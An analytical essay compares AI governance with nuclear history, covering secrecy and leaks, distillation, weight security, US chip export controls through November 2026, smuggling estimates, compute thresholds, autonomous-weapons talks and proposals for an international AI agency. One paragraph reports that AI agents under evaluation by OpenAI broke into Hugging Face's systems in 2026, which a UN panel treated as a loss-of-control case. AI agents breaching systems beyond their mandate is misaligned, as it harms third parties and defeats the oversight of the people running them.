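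Use of AI models spread much faster than development did. ChatGPT reached a million users in days and 100 million in months, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. Open models are also widely used. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume that OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March 2026. Nothing in nuclear history resembles this growth in use. The comparison with electricity would have predicted wide use, although electricity took decades to reach so many people.

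### Ord's argument about leaks

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that nuclear secrecy failed too. Toby Ord drew this lesson in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) and based a forecast on it.

By 1944 the head of the Soviet atomic bomb programme had about 3,000 pages of stolen documents in one batch alone, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages. In September 1941 Soviet spies obtained a summary of the British report on whether a bomb was feasible, at about the time American scientists saw it. In 1943 they learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and in 1945 they passed on detailed designs. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

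Ord infers that a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. No developer could then count on a lead long enough to make its AI safe, so safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of development. He grants some force to the objection that only the Soviets spied so well, and that they had unusual help from a large existing network and from Western communists. But he suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism did.

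Strictly speaking, the forecast is untested, because no AI company has had security like that of Los Alamos. But its implication that companies with weaker security would have short leads has held up. A lag of three to seven months falls within Ord's range and is close to the six months Bostrom imagined a control method might take. A short lag does not prove a leak, though, since rivals can also read what others publish, hire their staff or find the same answer themselves.

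Knowing that a new kind of model was possible explains DeepSeek's speed better than spying does. Ord thought one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb was possible, because governments hesitated to spend vast sums on something that might not work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once after Hiroshima. A company reveals that a new kind of model is possible as soon as it sells one. When OpenAI released o1-preview, everybody could see that it worked, even though OpenAI hid how. The Manhattan Project kept the possibility of a bomb secret for three years, until Hiroshima.

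### Theft and copying

Some theft of ideas has been documented. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computers on which Google trains AI. He stole them while he was setting up a company in China. These two cases make a short list compared with Ord's, and neither involved a leading model's weights.

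Others think there is far more espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he joked that a spy need only go to a San Francisco party. His deadline has passed, but the public record cannot settle the matter, because successful spies stay hidden, as Seborer did for decades. Much of the knowledge that leaves laboratories also leaves legally, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

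Companies can also learn from a rival's product through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and got a fairly good assistant for less than $600, not counting what Meta had spent on LLaMA. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

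These accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. A company also cannot easily surpass its source through distillation. But distillation makes secrecy much harder to maintain than it was in the 1940s, because every customer who can use a model can collect training data from it, and the Manhattan Project had no customers.

The main reply to Ord is that a company can guard its weights even if it cannot guard its ideas. Hundreds of people may know an idea that fits in a sentence, but the weights are a large file stored in a few places, and a thief has to move it. With an illustrative limit of one million bits per second on data leaving the building, a 700-gigabyte file would take 65 days to get out. Anthropic adopted limits of this general kind in May 2025. But a company that serves millions of users has to send out a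 lot of data, so it cannot set the limit very low.

The public evidence supports the reply so far. Nobody has published the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked after their developers gave them to outsiders. The defences look weaker against a determined state. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most laboratories were at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale devised at the think tank RAND, and stopping the most capable states would require level 5, which might take five years to develop. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that the necessary security exceeds anything yet achieved, including at Los Alamos.

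Guarding weights matters most when a company has a model no one else can match. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. Emberson and Edwards list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, as unreleased. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best private models than the table suggests. Holding a model back also prevents distillation, because rivals cannot query it. The companies made most of these decisions themselves, though in 2026 the US government also ordered one withdrawal.

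## Export controls on chips and models, 2018 to 2026

Secrecy did little to stop AI methods from spreading, and companies released the weights of many good models. Chips are harder to get, and a rival who knows how to train a leading model still needs tens of thousands of them. If AI followed the nuclear pattern, governments would ration chips as they ration plutonium and enriched uranium, and the countries they refused would fall well behind. The United States began to ration chips seriously in October 2022. Since then it has tightened the rules, extended them to the whole world, withdrawn the extension, allowed China to buy some of the chips it had banned, and tightened the rules again.

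### From software to hardware

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The law required the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies essential to national security and control their export. That November the department asked for comments on fourteen candidate categories. One was AI, and the examples listed included neural networks, computer vision and speech recognition, so a broad rule could have covered much of the field's everyday software.

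The Commerce Department ended up with one narrow control on AI software, issued in January 2020, which covered programs that identify objects in satellite images. Edelman had been right to doubt that export rules could separate military from civilian AI. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, a researcher at CSET, argued that controls on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to work because the software was already widely available, and that Washington should restrict the machines that make advanced chips. American policy over the next few years followed this advice fairly closely.

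The first target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which meant that American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. The department ended this in May 2020 with a version of the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made abroad falls under American law if the factory used American tools or software. Practically every advanced chip factory uses them, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021.

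The United States also sought to limit China's access to chipmaking machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with very short-wavelength light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the equipment. After American lobbying, the Dutch government withheld the export licence for China in 2019, and ASML has never shipped such a machine there. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on some older equipment in 2023. Together, the three governments covered nearly all of the important machines, whereas controlling nuclear goods had required a group of many governments to coordinate their rules.

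### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips, along with the tools, parts and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make them. The rule covered a chip if it reached two thresholds, one for speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The speed threshold was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

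Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reacted by making versions for China that were almost as fast but had slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the department replaced the connection test with a test of performance relative to chip size. In response, Nvidia made the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory that was poor at training models but good at running them.

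| Nvidia chip | TPP | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Banned from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Designed to pass the 2022 rule; banned from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Designed to pass the 2023 rule; halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,832 | Banned until the United States allowed some sales in January 2026 |

The year of H800 sales mattered because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of the chips, in a run of about 57 days. The company had bought them legally, and the department banned them a year later. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence of the loophole in the first version of the controls than of the controls' failure, though commentators in early 2025 often took it as proof that they had failed.

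### A framework for the whole world

By 2024 officials worried that China would get chips through other countries. A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted every country into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely. About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, could each import roughly 50,000 leading chips over three years, with more for companies that met security conditions. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could import none.

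The framework also introduced a licence requirement for model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Weights that developers had already published were exempt, because there was no point in licensing something anyone could download.

The AI Diffusion Framework is the closest any government has come to a non-proliferation system for AI. Like the NPT, it put countries into classes, and like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it set conditions on where the goods ended up. But the NPT was negotiated, and countries without nuclear weapons got something in return for signing it. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Karim Kamel, 2024) had argued that export limits would need a similar "grand bargain", with caps on computing power in return for a plan to share AI's benefits. The framework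 instead offered second-tier countries a quota that Washington could change at will.

The Trump administration dropped the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the compliance firm Kharon, officials complained that it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier. BIS promised a replacement, which took eighteen months, and nobody ever enforced the control on weights. (In June 2026 the department did use export powers against two of Anthropic's models, but that was an order to one company.)

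### Selling chips to China

The administration's policy on China changed several times. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly on the grounds that it might contain hidden controls.

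A larger concession followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS began considering applications case by case the following month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government collected its share as a tariff by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

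Nuclear history has no real counterpart to this. The United States did export reactors and fuel in the 1950s, but under safeguards and not to its main rival, and nobody proposed allowing plutonium sales to Moscow in return for a 25% commission. If officials had thought chips were as dangerous as bomb material, they would not have allowed the sales for any percentage. They treated chips as a valuable industrial product whose sale carried some risk, as the electricity comparison would suggest.

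The Chinese government blocked most of the sales. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and in August 2026 Beijing let in the first chips under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent each had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. A 25% levy on all those sales would have brought the US government $600 million.

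### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. American law restricted shipping the chips to China but generally did not stop a company in Malaysia from buying them and letting Chinese customers use them over the internet.

This practice drew attention through a scandal involving Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 8 November 2026, after he admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. In between, the Commerce Department issued the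 strictest chip rule since 2023. Officials had known about overseas renting for years, so the episode fits Dafoe's suggestion that governments act after a public shock rather than just when they learn of a danger.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Renting.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one.
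- **Existing customers.** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Shipments.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.
- **Repeal.** The framework of January 2025 formally goes, along with its category for model weights.

Companies in Singapore and Brazil, two of Horowitz's possible contenders in 2018, now need permission from Washington to buy the hardware.

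Even under this rule, Chinese companies may still rent computing power to recommend content, and may rent it inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). The first exception depends on separating harmless uses from dangerous ones, which Edelman thought might be impossible. It will be hard to enforce because the same chip can rank videos and train language models.

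*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require companies that rent out its chips to use a tool to verify their customers' identities and locations. Huang was due before Congress the next day.

### China's countermeasures

Countries that wanted nuclear goods in the 1970s could do little to retaliate against suppliers, but China can do more because it supplies materials that the chip industry and American armed forces need. It produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, Beijing banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

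Each government has since used its controls to restrain the other. China suspended the ban in November 2025 after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology limits while China keeps exporting critical minerals. The November 2026 rule strained that bargain just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meeting on 19 November was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

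Beijing's response was mild. It could have let its suspension of some dual-use export controls lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, so the threat of renewed controls remains. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout.

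### Compute compared with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, contains the most careful comparison of uranium with compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Hatz lists it among the works that treat the chip supply chain as equivalent to fissile material. Sastry and his coauthors pointed out that chips and uranium are both physical inputs that inspectors can count and few suppliers produce. But chips are harder to detect, and a trained model can be copied.

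| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A small number of states, with large plants | Nvidia designs most, TSMC makes most, and both depend on ASML's machines |
| Counting | By weight | By number and performance |
| Detecting | Radiation, and traces that plants leave in the surroundings | A single chip gives off nothing distinctive, though a large data centre uses a lot of power |
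| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations, few in number | Companies in most industries |
| Useful life | Thousands of years, or decades for a warhead's parts | A few years before better chips replace them |
| What one unit yields | Part of one bomb | Any number of training runs, each producing a model that costs almost nothing to copy |

Stopping a shipment of plutonium prevents a particular number of bombs, while stopping a shipment of chips delays a training run. If somebody elsewhere completes a similar run and publishes the weights, the buyer can have the model anyway. The buyer would still need chips to run it for many users, so chip controls are more reliable at limiting how much AI a country can use than at limiting how good its AI is.

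The amount that matters is also less stable for compute than for plutonium. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. Critics consider this too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6, but their dispute is over a factor of two or so, and the physics does not change from year to year. Kamel wrote that the significant quantity of compute would always be "a moving target", because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

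The size of the effect is easy to work out. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Halving every eight months means an improvement of 2.8 times a year, or roughly a tripling. If the yearly factor is *g*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take, after *t* years,

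C = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

With *g* = 3 and *t* = 4, this is 10²⁶ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. That is only about a fifth of the estimated computing used for Kimi K2.5.

The November rule shows why this matters. Models have mostly trained on 16-bit numbers, so a limit of 12 million TPP allows

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second,

or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, which leaves 3 × 10¹⁷. A Chinese company renting just under the limit from one data centre would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The table gives the position four years later.

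| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Time at the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | about a year |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 60 days |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 48 days |

The slowest rate is plausible. DeepSeek's V3.2, released 33 months after GPT-4, needed a fifth of the compute, which implies a gain of at least 1.8 times a year, and probably more, since it was also the better model. Whichever row is right, a limit that rules out a capability in 2026 will probably allow it by 2030. Measuring performance instead of counting chips does not help, because it accounts for better hardware but not better software.

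Chip controls may still help a country stay ahead as AI training becomes more efficient, because the leaders benefit from the same progress. If efficiency triples, a country with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much, and can presumably train a better model. But this doesn't show that chip controls can keep a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, out of everyone else's hands. Nuclear controls were meant to keep a danger out of others' hands, because a country's first few bombs matter far more than its ten-thousandth.

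### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling differ in what they count, but they all run to tens of thousands of chips or more. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Legitimate differences in how customs offices classify goods could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

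*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace restricted chips into China through university purchases, reshipment in Southeast Asia and the network of owners behind a $4.6 billion importer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is between 750,000 and about a million chips.

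Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, enforcing both bans perfectly would cut the total by nearly half, which explains why the November rule targeted renting. It also means the controls were perhaps half as effective for several years as they looked on paper.

Nuclear smuggling has involved much smaller quantities. Known seizures of plutonium and highly enriched uranium since the early 1990s have mostly been of grams, and of a few kilograms at most. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a few kilograms of plutonium are dangerous and a few hundred chips are not. But it suggests that chips, which thousands of legitimate companies buy in bulk, cannot be guarded the way bomb material is.

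### What China makes for itself

China's own production is growing from a low base. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and in September Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, projected in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire supports the controls, but Chinese factories do face the limits he described. Without ASML's best machines, they have to print the finest circuits in several passes, which is slow and spoils more chips.

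China's share of world compute is correspondingly small. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its list of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and recorded where the machines were, not who rented them, so China's actual share could be higher or lower.

Chinese developers have said fairly consistently that limited access to computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models and attributed this to having less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, put the chance that a Chinese company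 would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

These remarks deserve some weight because they are mildly embarrassing. They may be incomplete, though, because a company that used smuggled chips would be unlikely to say so.

### Do the controls work, or do they help Huawei?

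Supporters of the controls can point to all of this, and to Chinese companies paying smugglers for Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Chinese chips are not as good. The critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies could not. Before 2022 Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy from Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were faster and their engineers already knew Nvidia's software. Now they have no choice, and their money pays for Huawei's next generation of chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though he was not a neutral witness, having lobbied to sell there. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, an investor's column, expects the benefit to go to Huawei, Cambricon and others.

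The critics leave out that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted anything, as Hogarth's example of the Chinese chip fund showed in 2018. The best evidence for their view is that when the ban was relaxed, Beijing kept out most of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. It evidently believed that American chips would slow the development of Chinese ones, and was willing to accept weaker AI in the meantime to gain independence.

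Both sides are probably right, but about different periods. The controls have reduced Chinese developers' access to compute since about 2023, and will reduce it further if the rule on renting holds. They have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which will help them later if their factories can work around the missing machines. Nobody can yet tell how long that will take, and the nuclear case shows that such estimates can be far off. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's good uranium and thought that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little ore. Soviet prospectors found more, the occupied parts of Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied much of the rest, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four years.

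The nuclear analogy correctly predicted that governments would ration AI's scarce input, at least for the United States and the two allies that make chipmaking machines. It was only partly right that the countries they refused would fall well behind, since China is far behind in compute but only months behind in the quality of its open models. The electricity analogy did no better, since it correctly implied that controls on something so widely used would leak, but not that they would still hurt the countries they targeted.

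Most of the correct individual predictions came from people who studied the industry. Flynn was right that hardware was the place to act, and Bostrom correctly wrote in 2016 that governments could control it to a degree. Horowitz expected countries without enough computing power to get advanced systems through trade, agreements or theft, and China has tried all three. He did not mention renting computing power over the internet, which became one of the most important routes. It has no nuclear equivalent, because enriched uranium, unlike a trained model, cannot be downloaded.

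## Arms control and the idea of an IAEA for AI, 2014 to 2026

Washington could ration chips with the help of two allies. Arms control is harder because rivals have to limit themselves and believe that the others are doing the same. Most people who applied nuclear history to AI before 2020 recommended treaties but few predicted them, so there are fewer forecasts to score here. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas came closest to making some in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), which drew three lessons from the nuclear record.

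### Norms, experts and accidents

Maas thought that a norm against a weapon can slow the weapon's spread once states build the norm into institutions. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it now, though many others could have built one. The NPT is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that did not build their own.

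He also thought that organised groups of experts who share an understanding of a problem, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can get arms control started. In 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed five years later.

Maas was more pessimistic about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had coined the term "normal accidents" for failures bound to happen eventually in complicated systems with closely linked parts, however careful the operators are. In November 1979, for instance, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack. Maas expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to such accidents, and concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. A supervisor who sees only the machine's output is unlikely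 to notice when that output is wrong. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries supervised by human crews shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq.

The lesson about norms has held up worst so far. At a February 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain, on responsible military use of AI, 35 of the 85 governments attending signed a declaration of principles. The United States and China, the two leading developers, did not sign, and a norm without their support is unlikely to slow military AI much. The lesson about experts has held up better. AI researchers helped put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda and now advise the UN, but they have yet to obtain a limit on any weapon. The lesson about accidents is hard to judge because armed forces rarely publish their failures.

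### What makes a limit possible

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts at arms control going back to ancient prohibitions to explain why states accept some limits and refuse others. It argues that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether others can check compliance, and how many states have to join.

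They considered military value the most important factor. States gave up permanently blinding lasers fairly easily, but limits on submarines and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime once commanders found them hard to follow. In their account, armies in the middle of a war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. States can sometimes do without formal inspections if each side can see enough of what the other is doing.

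The criteria separate two limits that diplomats have discussed for AI.

| Factor | Ban on weapons that choose their own targets | Rule that only humans order nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what states give up | High, since such weapons keep working when an enemy jams the radio link | Low, since leaders want to keep this decision |
| Horribleness | Campaigners rate it high, and many armed forces disagree | Very high |
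| Clarity | Poor, since governments have not agreed on a definition | Good |
| Checking | Very hard, because a software update can make a drone autonomous | Very hard |
| States needed | Dozens | Nine |

By this reasoning, a rule keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons should come first, even though nobody can verify compliance. It did come first, in a modest form, in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended in 2021. Their statement was not a treaty and required almost nothing of either government.

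Scharre and Lamberth kept Scharre's 2019 view that states might limit particular military uses of AI but probably not all of them. This has been correct so far, but it was a fairly safe forecast because the same is true of most general-purpose technologies.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. They held a first informal meeting of experts in May 2014, and a formal group began work in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about the weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

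The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. This rule affected the text negotiated at the review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) followed the drafts through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

At first, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key words in brackets, and one proposal was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon, but according to Løvold nobody seemed to know what it meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions"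 and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the other two words had been removed.

Governments decided on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They have not decided whether it will be binding, and Russia and the United States can each block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result significant but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists told reporters that a few armed forces had already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not on a large scale.

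Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced little, but nuclear arms control began about as slowly. American and Soviet diplomats started arguing over the Baruch Plan in June 1946. Twelve years later, in 1958, the IAEA was a year old, no treaty limited anyone's weapons, and the nuclear powers were about to begin an informal pause in testing that lasted less than three years. The first treaty to restrict testing came in 1963, seventeen years after the talks began. On the same schedule, the first treaty on autonomous weapons would come in 2031.

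Supporters of a treaty have a quicker precedent. When the same convention produced only weak rules on land mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a ban fourteen months later. Løvold thinks states that are serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do something similar. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a ban on autonomous weapons without the major powers would bind the states whose restraint matters least. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear a Russian invasion, as one would expect from Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value.

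### From an agency to a panel

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably eventually need an international agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would have authority over any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases. In June UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and pointed out that only member states could create it.

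Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe had already given a careful account, in a 2021 paper, of how the most ambitious proposal of this kind, the Baruch Plan, failed. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everybody's existence. A world authority for atomic energy was official American policy by 1946, though the idea would have looked absurd a few years earlier.

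Zaidi and Dafoe also found that this support was fragile and partly cynical. Some officials backed the plan because they expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Secrecy made things worse, since few of the people arguing about the bomb knew much about it. Scientists had technical authority but often lacked political skill, and policy was more improvised than guided by a grand strategy. The lesson for AI is that a crisis can make a world agency respectable without making governments willing to obey it.

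Something like a small crisis occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of this combination. The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

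Nuclear comparisons multiplied in September 2026. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that one contender to succeed Guterres wanted AI rules like those on nuclear weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, cited the handling of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that governments can manage global risks. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that company heads "pleaded with the United Nations" to regulate what they were building.

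Governments chose something much weaker than an agency like the IAEA. The UN's advisory body on AI considered an agency in 2024 but did not recommend one for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States and one other country voted against.

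The panel released its first findings in July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), its main worry was that evidence of AI's dangers might become clear only when it was too late to act. The first yearly meeting followed in Geneva and lasted two days, as reported in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

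Some governments have institutes that test advanced models. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand documents from developers and fine them. But its authority comes from controlling access to the European market, so it has no power over a Chinese military laboratory.

| Body | Main power | Main limit |
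|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements and reports violations to the UN Security Council | Needs a state's consent to an extra agreement for wider access |
| UN scientific panel | Publishes assessments | Cannot demand information or inspect anything |
| UN yearly dialogue | Brings governments, companies and others together | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| National testing institutes | Examine models, mostly by agreement with the developer | Have no authority abroad |
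| European Commission | Demands documents, evaluates models and imposes fines | Covers only developers that serve the European market |

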